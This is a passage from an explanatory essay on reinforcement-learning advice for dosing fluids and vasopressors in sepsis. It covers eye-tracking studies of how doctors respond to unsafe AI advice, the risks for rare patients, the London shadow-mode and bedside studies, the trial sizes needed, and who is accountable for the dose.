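The doctors in the simulation wore eye-tracking glasses, and 19 of them had usable data. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted fixations, the times a doctor's gaze rested on each part of the room. Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704), but nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation drew 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Doctors also didn't look at the chart or monitor significantly more often when the advice was unsafe.

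The researchers showed the same explanations with safe and unsafe advice for each patient, so clinicians could not have used them to spot the unsafe advice. The result therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless.

The screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, its predicted effect on mortality, the most important measurements, and the three recorded patients who had most influenced the recommendation. Doctors rated the patient examples lowest, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet these may be the most useful explanation for an unusual patient, since they could show that the recommendation was based on patients quite unlike her.

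### When the doctor has no experience to draw on

The six simulated patients had sepsis from common causes, such as pneumonia and urinary infection. The 83 percent rate therefore comes from doctors checking advice about illnesses they knew well. No experiment has measured the rate for rare patients.

The rate at which clinicians reject bad advice could be much lower. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10 percent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. They also cite a radiology study in which specialists rejected bad advice far more often than non-specialists. Both studies involved diagnosis, but a doctor treating sepsis also judges a recommendation partly by comparing it with the treatment she would expect to give.

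In the earlier example, a system makes 45 bad recommendations for 900 common patients and 40 for 100 rare ones. If doctors stop 83 percent of the bad recommendations in both groups, about eight get through for common patients and seven for rare ones. If doctors stop only 40 percent of those for rare patients, 24 get through in that group. Rare patients, a tenth of the total, would then receive about three quarters of the bad recommendations that doctors don't stop.

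*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) examined how several kinds of AI display affected the way 25 doctors in specialist training reasoned about four complex, atypical sepsis cases. Each display drew on the 100 most similar patients in MIMIC-IV. For one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, and nine of those 12 prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered diuretics.

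Doctors also found reasons for advice that surprised them. When a display favoured stopping both fluids and vasopressors, one doctor reasoned that a sedative might be causing the patient's low blood pressure. Several others accepted surprising plans after thinking of a justification. These justifications can be insightful, but an experienced doctor may also be able to think of a plausible reason for a recommendation that exists only because six patients happened to survive.

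Some displays gave no prediction for a treatment that fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received. One doctor complained that such a display "just never really provided an answer". Others took the lack of examples as a sign that their plan was wrong. One decided against diuretics after seeing that "pretty much nobody did that". But a low count can't show whether a treatment is harmful or just seldom needed. The rule also doesn't check how similar the 100 patients are, and even a patient who resembles no one in the data has 100 nearest neighbours.

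In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians discussing a sepsis case were sceptical of AI for routine steps but more open to it for complex decisions. Five people are too few to generalise from, but if the pattern is common, doctors will be most receptive to advice where records are often scarcest. Policies that defer to the doctor would then be withholding advice in the cases where she may most want it.

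### Silent and bedside studies in London

Imperial College London planned two studies of the AI Clinician in British intensive care units. The registry entry for the first, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, describes a test in "shadow mode" at two London hospital trusts, in which the system produces recommendations that the doctors treating the patient don't see. Other doctors review the case, give their own doses before and after seeing the system's, and rate its doses on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The study also records missing data, delays and crashes. Its target was 15 participants.

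Shadow mode is a safe way to find technical faults and obviously bad doses. It can't show whether the advice improves survival, because patients still receive the doses their doctors choose. A trial this small is also unlikely to reveal rare failures. Even if all 15 participants were patients, a fault affecting one patient in 50 would have about a 74 percent chance of not appearing.

The second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants. Doctors would say whether the dose seemed right, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were giving it. The main aim was to find out whether the system could work in a busy unit, as preparation for a large randomised trial.

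The entry for the second study describes the shadow-mode testing as already done. Neither study appears to have published results, and registry copies in 2026 list the status of both as unknown. Imperial College London last updated the entry for the bedside study on 28 February 2023, when the study was due to finish that June.

### No randomised trial of a learned dosing policy

No randomised trial appears to have tested a learned policy for dosing fluids or vasopressors in sepsis. Sivaraman's 2026 paper reports that no hospital has adopted such a system. Nguyen and colleagues describe most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective and hypothesis-generating.

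Randomised trials of other AI tools show that such research is possible. In one trial, reported by Clinical Trials Arena, a language model gave 66 doctors feedback on how well they followed a US checklist for early sepsis care. The trial covered 301 patients but tested adherence to existing rules, not new doses.

A trial of a dosing policy would have to be much larger. In the registry entry for the shadow-mode study, the Imperial team estimates that the AI Clinician could reduce mortality by a relative 10 percent. The AI Clinician's 2018 score implies a far larger reduction, of more than half, even if later rewards aren't discounted. If 20 percent of patients die under usual care, a trial would need about 12,000 patients to detect a fall to 18 percent with 80 percent power. If doctors followed only half the advice and this halved the benefit, it would need about 49,000.

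Even a trial of 12,000 patients would provide little evidence about rare patients. If 1 percent of participants had a particular condition, each arm would include about 60 of them, too few to detect anything but a very large benefit or harm.

### Who is accountable for the dose

Habli and colleagues use the AI Clinician to discuss moral accountability rather than legal liability. On a common philosophical view, people are responsible for an action if they controlled it and understood it and its likely consequences. They are still responsible if they lacked control because they were reckless, or lacked understanding because they were negligent.

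A doctor who follows the AI Clinician makes the final choice but doesn't control how the system interprets the data, and she may not know why it recommended the dose. The system can't record fluid lost through sweat and breathing, for example, so it might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much. A doctor who could see the excess fluid and followed the advice anyway would bear much of the blame.

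Habli and colleagues argue that leaving the decision to doctors puts them in a dilemma: the system adds little if they work out the dose themselves, and they have even less control and understanding if they accept its advice blindly. But this leaves out the value of a second opinion. In the simulation, doctors prescribed first and saw the advice afterwards, so they could use it to reconsider their own choice. A second opinion is useful only if the doctor can judge between the two opinions, and doing so is hardest with a rare patient.

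Overriding the system is also risky, because a patient may die after her doctor rejects advice that would have saved her. Nagendran and colleagues suggest in the eye-tracking paper that using AI too little is the less dangerous error, at least legally, because the patient still gets standard care. This gives doctors a reason to override when in doubt. The incentive could reverse if hospitals made such a system part of standard care.

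*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends recording how the system presents its advice, when doctors override it and how long they take to respond. This log would help establish what a doctor knew at the time. It should also include her reasons. If she gives less fluid because the patient looks overloaded with fluid, and only the dose is recorded, a later version of the policy will learn from that dose without the reason for it.

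Habli and colleagues want assessments of accountability to include developers and safety engineers. The case for this is especially strong for rare patients. The doctor treating the woman recovering from heart bypass surgery would have seen the large recommended doses with no sign that they were based on six patients. The developers of such a system have that number in their table. They share responsibility for the doctor not knowing it if they leave it off the screen, but the doctor bears more of the responsibility if they display it and she follows the advice without further checks.
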